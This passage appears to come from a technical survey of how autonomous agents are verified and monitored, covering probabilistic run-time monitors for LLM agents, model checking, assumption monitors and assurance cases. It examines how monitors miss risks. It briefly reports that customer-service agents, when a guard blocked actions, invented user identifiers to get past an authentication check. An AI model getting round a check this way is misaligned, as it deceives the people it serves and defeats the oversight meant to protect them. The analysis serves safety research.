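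Wang and colleagues ran the driving tests on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. These tests therefore show that the method works with other kinds of agent, but provide no evidence about agents built on language models. They compared the method with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. The table gives the average warning time in seconds before a violation, with REDriver at its most sensitive setting.

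| Scenario | ProbGuard, *θ* = 0.3 | ProbGuard, *θ* = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard warned before every violation. However, at *θ* = 0.7 it also raised a false alarm on every safe drive, so it did no better than a monitor that always sounds an alarm. At *θ* = 0.5 it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives. Only the results at *θ* = 0.3, where there were no false alarms, are much use for judging the monitor. At that threshold, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios and later in three. The comparison is incomplete because Wang and colleagues do not report REDriver's false alarms.

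A warning must also arrive in time. Each check took about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests, and Wang and colleagues suggest running one only every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. The warnings in scenarios 3 and 4 could therefore come after the violation. In the household tests, calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds on average, but looking up a stored one took 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states and under 50 milliseconds with 32. The lookup time is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to reply.

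Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of ProbGuard's early-warning result as "Very Low", which means larger studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They give the same rating to seven of the nine main claims in their survey.

### Learning while the agent runs

AgentGuard builds its model while the agent runs. A developer defines the states and actions in a configuration file, and every tool the agent uses adds a transition to an MDP. A background process updates the probabilities and regularly runs the model checker Storm. The results appear on a dashboard and can trigger an alert or an automatic response, such as ending a run that is likely to exceed its budget. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The work is a proof of concept and does not measure how well its predictions match what happens.

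Koohestani models the agent as an MDP and uses Pmax=? [F success] to predict how likely a fix is, which overstates the agent's chance of success. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the first option leads to a successful repair with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5. But an MDP leaves the choice of tool open, so the query returns 0.8, the result for an agent that always picks the better tool.

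*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to AgentGuard, proposes a warning when Pmin=? [F failure] exceeds a limit. This number is also optimistic. In the example it is 0.2, although the agent fails half the time, so a limit of 0.3 would produce no warning. Pmax=? [F failure] would give the worst case, 0.6, and a Markov chain that includes the recorded tool frequencies would give the actual value.

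TriCEGAR also replaces hand-written states, which developers have to revise whenever the agent's tools or memory change, with states learned from past runs. It builds a decision tree from questions such as "have the tests passed?" or "has the agent written any files?", and each leaf becomes a state. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered traces of a file-handling agent, it detected runs with an unusual length or balance of reading and writing. It also raised many false alarms about the balance, which Koohestani and colleagues attribute to states that are too coarse. They plan to split such states automatically but have not yet built this step.

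Other recent work also derives small models from traces. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) presents a method that builds a finite-state machine in milliseconds and uses it to predict failures and stop runs early. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guide the choice of states.

### When the learned model is wrong

Suppose a new language model makes the cooking robot leave the kitchen 80% of the time instead of 40%. If nothing else changes, the risk in the kitchen rises from 0.14 to 0.50, but a monitor that uses the old traces still reports 0.14. A new prompt or tool can have the same effect. Online learning corrects the error slowly if old observations keep their full weight. Developers should therefore collect new traces after every change, or at least test whether the old probabilities still fit. Testing for a large change can take very little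 data. If the robot leaves the kitchen on eight of its next ten visits, the old model is probably wrong, because under that model the chance of eight or more departures is about 1%.

States that are too coarse are harder to notice because the overall frequencies can be correct. Suppose an office agent deletes a folder after each project, and a backup exists in 90 of 100 cases. If the states do not record whether there is a backup, every deletion has an estimated 0.1 risk of losing data, and a monitor with *θ* = 0.7 allows them all. With the backup included, the risk is 0 in 90 cases and 1 in the other ten, and the monitor would stop those ten.

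TriCEGAR's tree could miss this distinction however much data it had, because it separates situations when doing so helps predict the agent's next action, and an agent that ignores backups deletes the folder either way. The dangerous cases are often those where the agent overlooks the danger and behaves as usual. Koohestani and colleagues mention the alternative of separating situations by whether the run later violates the property. That would show that backups matter, but only if the agent had already lost data in some recorded runs.

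The monitor's interventions also change the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard adds its warning to the prompt, but the original traces contained no such warnings. The warning doesn't change the abstract state, so the calculated risk stays the same even if the agent has started to correct its mistake. A designer could add "the agent has received a warning" to the states and collect traces with the monitor switched on.

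Guards that block actions can alter behaviour even more. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked one action, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. Traces recorded without the guard would contain few of these attempts, so a model learned from those traces would underestimate the risk of such attempts.

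## What the combined result guarantees and how it is validated

Whether a developer writes a model by hand or learns it from traces, a result about the model applies to the real machine only under certain conditions. Suppose the parking car's rules have passed a design-time check, and the car checks its actions at run time. The joint result is then a conditional statement. If

- the agent's beliefs about its surroundings are correct,
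- the running program behaves like the rules that the designer checked, and
- the model of the surroundings contains everything that matters, with accurate probabilities,

then the rules never conflict, and the chosen action leads to a collision within the period that the prediction covers (its horizon) with probability at most *p*.

Here *p* is the limit that the agent applies to its actions, such as 0.05. If no action meets the limit and the agent uses its fallback, the risk may be higher. The two checks establish only the conclusions, so the conditions need other evidence:

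| Part of the statement | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The rules never conflict | Design-time check with MCMAS |
| The chosen action's risk is at most *p* | Run-time check with PRISM |
| The beliefs are correct | Neither check; sensor tests |
| The program matches the checked rules | Neither check; tests of the code and its translation |
| The model of the surroundings is adequate | Neither check; trials and monitoring |

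The absence of conflicts depends on fewer conditions than the predicted risk does. The design-time check covers every combination of beliefs in the model, right or wrong, so the rules stay free of conflicts even when a sensor fails. In a keynote talk, Dennis puts this kind of result plainly: if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. It may still hit an obstacle that it has not noticed, or its brakes may fail. (Nor does the absence of conflicts make the rules safe, as the design-time examples showed.)

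The predicted risk depends on all three conditions. In the earlier example, the collision risk was 0.003 if the car stopped for a pedestrian and 0.06 if it drove on. If the camera misses one pedestrian in ten and the car drives on each time, the real risk is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.0087, nearly three times the 0.003 that PRISM returns.

Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, state a drone's guarantees as conditional on assumptions. The drone inspects pylons and chooses among 17 actions based on 16 variables, which have 221,184 possible combinations of values. They first try to prove a property without any assumptions. If the proof fails, they use the model checker's counterexamples to find a missing assumption, add it and check again, repeating this until the proof succeeds. For example, the drone is guaranteed to tell its operator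 about a low battery only if the communication link is never lost. They also assume that the drone always reads the variables correctly.

A designer using this method can keep adding assumptions until almost any property is true. The guarantee does not cover a lost link, even though the drone's engineers clearly expect one, since it is among the three link states the drone monitors. If two assumptions contradict each other, the proof succeeds whatever the drone does. A designer can detect this by using the model checker to test whether any course of events satisfies all the assumptions.

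### From one decision to a whole mission

The limit *p* applies to a single decision. A five-minute search for a parking space contains 3,000 reasoning cycles of 100 milliseconds. If each decision carried an independent risk of 0.001, the total risk would be 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. Keeping the total to 1% would require a limit of about 0.0000034 per decision.

Adding up the predicted risks usually overstates the danger, because the predictions cover overlapping periods. If each prediction covers five seconds, the same possible collision can appear in 50 successive predictions. Five minutes contain only 60 separate five-second periods, so if the car chose a plan with a risk of at most 0.001 at the start of each period and then kept to it, the total risk would be at most 60 × 0.001, or 6%.

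But the car chooses again every 100 milliseconds, and each choice may add a risk of 0.001. A car that meets the limit every time could approach a total risk of about 95% if it edges closer to a crowd in every cycle. The total could be anywhere from zero to that figure, so a claim about the risk of the whole mission needs a separate argument.

One option is the whole-mission Markov chain described earlier, which includes how the agent chooses its actions. For the car, the chain would also have to include how often pedestrians appear and what the car does when there are several, so it would be much larger than a model of one encounter.

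Alternatively, the designer can prove that a safe fallback is always available. The designer shows that the car can stop before reaching anyone when it sets off, and that every permitted action leads only to situations in which it can still do so. The car can then stop safely at any moment, however long the mission lasts. Some risk remains because the proof doesn't cover failures such as worn brakes or an undetected pedestrian. The car also has to reject any action that could leave it unable to stop in time, even if PRISM calculates a very low risk for that action.

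In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) verify a fallback for an unmanned underwater vehicle. When a sensor's measurement rate changes, the vehicle has two seconds to find settings that meet its requirements. If it finds none, it must reduce its speed to zero. Before deployment, they use Uppaal to check that the controller always switches to this fallback. The check does not cover whether zero speed is safe at the vehicle's location.

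They treat a currency-trading system the same way, with "place no order" as its fallback. Their written requirement is that the system must skip the order if it has found no suitable settings within two seconds. Their published formula requires only that after two seconds of analysis the controller *eventually* plans to skip the order, with no limit on the delay. Proving the formula therefore guarantees less than the written requirement demands.

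### Matching the model to the program

Several of the models described earlier differ from the programs they represent. For example, LISA's PRISM model can run a plan twice where the agent runs it once.

Calinescu and colleagues draw their controller as a set of timed automata, check these in Uppaal, and then run the same automata on the vehicle with an interpreter, so they don't have to translate the controller into code. The interpreter has to be correct, and the evidence for this is a large set of tests, not a proof. Developers can reuse the interpreter and its tests for every new system, but they still have to write the code that connects the controller to its sensors and motors, and the functions that the automata call to make decisions. An error in this code could make the vehicle behave differently from the verified automata.

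LISA's developers could check the program against its translation by feeding both the same sensor readings and comparing the resulting beliefs and plans after every cycle. A run in which the sea stays rough after the boat has received its instructions would reveal the repeated plan. Such tests cannot cover every sequence of readings, but they take little effort, and developers can rerun them automatically after every change to the program.

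### Comparing a proof, a simulation and a trial

A perfectly translated model can still misrepresent the world. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) look for such errors by testing the same requirement with a model checker, a simulator and a real robot. When the results disagree, they investigate the cause and correct the models or the requirement.

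Their robot picks up an object, such as a table leg, and hands it to a person. It lets go when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, pulling on it and touching it. At least 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory and at least 60% in a research laboratory. The results came in this order:

| Test | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM, with guessed sensor error rates | Almost 100% |
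| Simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trial with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation, adjusted to the trial | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| PRISM, with error rates from the trial | Almost 100% |
| PRISM, with the model's structure corrected | 88.0% |

The first PRISM model allowed for sensor errors but not for the robot dropping the object, which nobody had considered. The simulated robot often dropped it, but the simulator exaggerated the problem. In a separate test, the real robot dropped the object in only 3 of 100 attempts. In the trial with volunteers, two handovers failed because the robot dropped the object, seven because it did not detect the person's pull, and three because it did not locate their hand.

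Entering the trial's error rates into PRISM barely changed the result, because the model treated every sensor reading as an independent attempt. The modelled robot missed a pull in 7% of readings, but it could try again and soon succeed. In the trial, however, the robot failed to detect the pull in 7% of *handovers*. The people in those handovers pulled too gently, so further readings could fail for the same reason. Webster and colleagues corrected the model so that each sensor succeeds or fails once per handover.

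The parking car's designers could make the same mistake. If a camera misses 5% of pedestrians independently in each image, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in all of ten successive images is about one in ten trillion. But if the camera misses 5% of pedestrians because they wear dark clothes that it cannot detect at night, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten images is 5%.

The final agreement looks more impressive than it is. PRISM's last result is essentially the product of four measured success rates:

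0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

The first three come from the same trial whose result the model was supposed to match, and the fourth comes from the simulation. Webster and colleagues also adjusted the simulator by trial and error until its failure rates resembled those in the trial. The models therefore fit the data, but this does not show that they can predict new results. Testing that would mean changing a condition, such as the object or the time limit, predicting the new success rate and then running another trial.

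Webster and colleagues give the average of their three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but that range measures only how close the three results are to each other. With 88 successes in 100 attempts, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 82% to 94%. The interval may be wider, because two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the twelve failures. The conclusion that the robot is good enough for the laboratory but not for the factory still seems right.

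The comparison was most useful for finding mistakes that a single method would have missed. The simulation exposed a crash in the robot's control program that happened once in 500 runs and never in the trial. The robot also broke a speed limit at the start in 20 of 98 trial runs and 63 of 500 simulated runs. PRISM could not have found this because its model does not include speed.

The simulation and the real trial also disagreed because of how a requirement was worded. The robot must hand over the object if the person is ready, and it did so in all 446 simulated cases but in only 88 of 98 real ones. The simulation's test counted a person as ready when the sensors reported it, so it could not detect sensor errors, whereas in the trial observers judged whether the person was ready. A designer who checks rules about an agent's beliefs also has to watch for treating what the agent believes as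 what is true.

### Comparing predicted risks with what happens

The Sheffield car produces a prediction for every encounter, so a trial could test the predictions directly. Engineers would group the encounters by predicted risk and count how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian. In 200 encounters with a predicted probability of 0.10, for instance, this should happen about 20 times, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 30. If it happened 40 times, the predicted risk would be too low. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues report no such trial data for their car.

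A good match would also apply only to similar surroundings. *ML-MAS* (2023), which describes a different self-driving system, notes that the Sheffield agent is rather simple and drives only in a parking lot.

Coming within a metre of someone is a useful event to test because it is fairly common. Collisions should be far too rare to be useful for testing. Engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the risk per encounter is below 0.001.

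The comparison should use the actions that the car chose, because a car that picks the lowest predicted risk tends to pick estimates that are too low, even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose slowing down and stopping both have a true risk of 0.02, and each estimate is independently either 0.01 or 0.03, with equal probability. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is 0.01, and the car picks that action. The average predicted risk of its chosen action is therefore 0.015. With four such actions, the average falls to about 0.011.

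Simulation can supply many more encounters than a trial. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* uses the driving simulator CARLA to verify complete driving systems with AI components. However, simulated pedestrians behave as programmed. If the simulator and the PRISM model both use a probability of 0.6 that a pedestrian walks on, their agreement is no evidence that real pedestrians walk on with that probability. More simulated data does not help. Similarly, ProbGuard's bound covers errors from too few traces but not from badly chosen states.

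### Monitoring the assumptions

An assumption that held in every trial can still fail later. For this reason, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same list of assumptions to verify an agent and to monitor it during operation.

Developers write the list of assumptions in a simple language with three kinds of constraint: one belief requires or excludes another, one belief must come before another, or an action must cause a belief. From this list, the software generates a test environment for the program model checker AJPF, which explores only the inputs that the assumptions allow. It also generates a monitor. During operation, the monitor checks every action and every belief change that comes from the sensors, and it raises an error if the assumptions do not allow that event next.

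One test used a cruise control agent similar to the one described earlier. When any combination of inputs was possible, AJPF explored 7,378 states in just over 12 minutes. It explored 2,947 states in four and a half minutes under the assumptions that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and that the car does not reach the speed limit until the driver has accelerated at least once.

The assumption about the speed limit is strange for cruise control, which is supposed to bring the car up to the limit by itself. If it did so before the driver had touched the accelerator, the car would be in a situation that AJPF had not checked. But the monitor would report this the first time it happened.

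Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that the driver can always overrule the agent. They wanted to prove that the car always eventually either believes it is safe or brakes. This is false if the driver keeps accelerating in a dangerous situation, but AJPF can prove it under the assumption that drivers never do so. In their simulator, unsafe acceleration could cause a crash. The monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the driver accelerated, but reporting it does not stop the car. The agent needs a fallback for this case, with a proof that does not use the broken assumption.

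The other test used a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. AJPF ran out of memory without assumptions, but with nine it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that the command to open the rover's camera mast always results in the belief that the mast is open. Ferrando and colleagues then made the mast fail. The monitor raised an error only when the rover sent its next command, to turn. The constraints have no deadlines, so the monitor would not have reported anything if the rover had waited for the mast to open. A car would need assumptions with time limits.

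The monitor took an average of 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover, and it hardly affected memory use. Even several events would take up only a few percent of the Sheffield car's 100-millisecond cycle. The monitor's main limitation is that it reads the agent's beliefs rather than the world. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the agent continues to believe that the road is safe, and the monitor detects no broken assumption. Detecting such errors requires an independent source of information, such as a second type of sensor.

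### Assurance cases and standards

Regulators and customers need this evidence in a form they can judge. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as a proof, a simulation or a test. Developers already write such cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control.

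When a system changes its own settings, its assurance case can become out of date. ENTRUST, a method from Calinescu and colleagues, therefore completes the case in two stages. Before deployment, developers fill in the evidence they already have, such as the proof that the fallback is always available, and leave placeholders for claims that depend on conditions during operation. Each time the system changes its settings, the software fills the placeholders with new results from PRISM.

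The underwater vehicle, for example, must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. At first it uses two of its three sensors and travels at 2.8 metres per second. In one simulated scenario, one of these sensors slows from four measurements per second to one. With the old settings, the vehicle would take only 13 measurements in 10 metres. PRISM evaluates 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, and the vehicle switches from the faulty sensor to the unused one and speeds up to 3.2 metres per second. The software adds PRISM's results to the assurance case as evidence that the new settings meet the requirements.

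On a laptop, the design-time checks took less than 12 minutes per property. The run-time analysis took under 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and under 2 seconds for the trading system, but the time grew exponentially with the number of sensors or services. Both systems switch to their fallback after two seconds, which leaves little room for larger models. Calinescu and colleagues consider the method suitable for up to a few hundred combinations of settings. They tested it only with simulated changes and acknowledge that it has not been tried in the real world.

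In ENTRUST, the new evidence comes from the same model that the software uses to choose the settings. If the model is wrong, the software will choose bad settings and add a false justification for them to the assurance case. A simple remedy would be to count the measurements the vehicle actually takes over the next few hundred metres and add those figures to the case.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest that human operators could approve major changes before they take effect. This could work for a slow underwater vehicle, but no operator can approve the ten decisions a car makes each second. A car could still record its beliefs, the permitted actions and their predicted risks in every cycle, so that investigators can reconstruct its decisions after an accident.

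Existing standards provide some of the claims for such a case. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight. Awaad, Elged and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, turn safety requirements from both standards into properties that a monitor checks in a driving simulator. Webster and colleagues based some of their requirements on robot standards, including a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second for the robot's hand when it is within 10 centimetres of a person. They point out that such requirements are ambiguous until an engineer relates them to the variables of a particular system.

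There is less agreement on how regulators should assess an agent's decisions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues write that regulators "grapple" with autonomous systems, and propose a roadmap for developing guidelines, with case studies from seven fields. Calinescu and colleagues cite British aviation rules that allowed small unmanned aircraft to adapt some functions on their own, including collision avoidance, provided a human operator could see the aircraft. The IEEE P7009 standards project focuses on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, which is closely related to proving that a fallback is always available. Fisher co-wrote a 2021 paper on the project's development.

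### Proofs in an open world

An objection to all these methods is that a proof covers only the variables in the model, while a real street contains things nobody modelled, such as a dog running after a ball or a shopping trolley rolling down a slope. If the model contains only cars and pedestrians, the predicted risk from a dog is zero.

Dennis and colleagues respond by stating the assumptions about the world separately, as in their proof about the rescue robot. Engineers can then test each assumption, a monitor can check for violations, and a regulator can reject assumptions that seem unrealistic.

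This reply works well for the logical check. The agent's rules depend only on its beliefs, of which there are finitely many. The car's software has to classify the dog as a pedestrian, as some other obstacle or as nothing, and the designer has checked the rules for each case. An unexpected object can therefore make the car act on a false belief, but only in a state the designer has already checked.

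The reply is less convincing for the predicted risk. If the car takes the dog for a pedestrian, PRISM will use the probabilities that a person stops, walks on or moves behind another vehicle. The result will look as precise as any other, even though it doesn't reflect how dogs behave. An agent could reduce this problem by using probabilities only when it is confident about what it has detected, and treating everything else as an obstacle that may move in any direction.

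Writing assumptions down also helps only with the ones somebody has thought of. No one had listed "the robot does not drop the object" as an assumption until Webster and colleagues saw the robot drop it in simulation. Developers therefore also need tests that can reveal failures they did not anticipate, and they can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of event that occurred exactly once by the total number of observations. In Webster and colleagues' 500 adjusted simulations, only the program crash occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure is 1 in 500. An estimate based on a single event is very rough, and it covers only what the simulator can produce. For example, a driving simulator that doesn't include dogs can't reveal failures involving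 them. An estimate for a car therefore has to come from real streets, and it applies only to streets like those.
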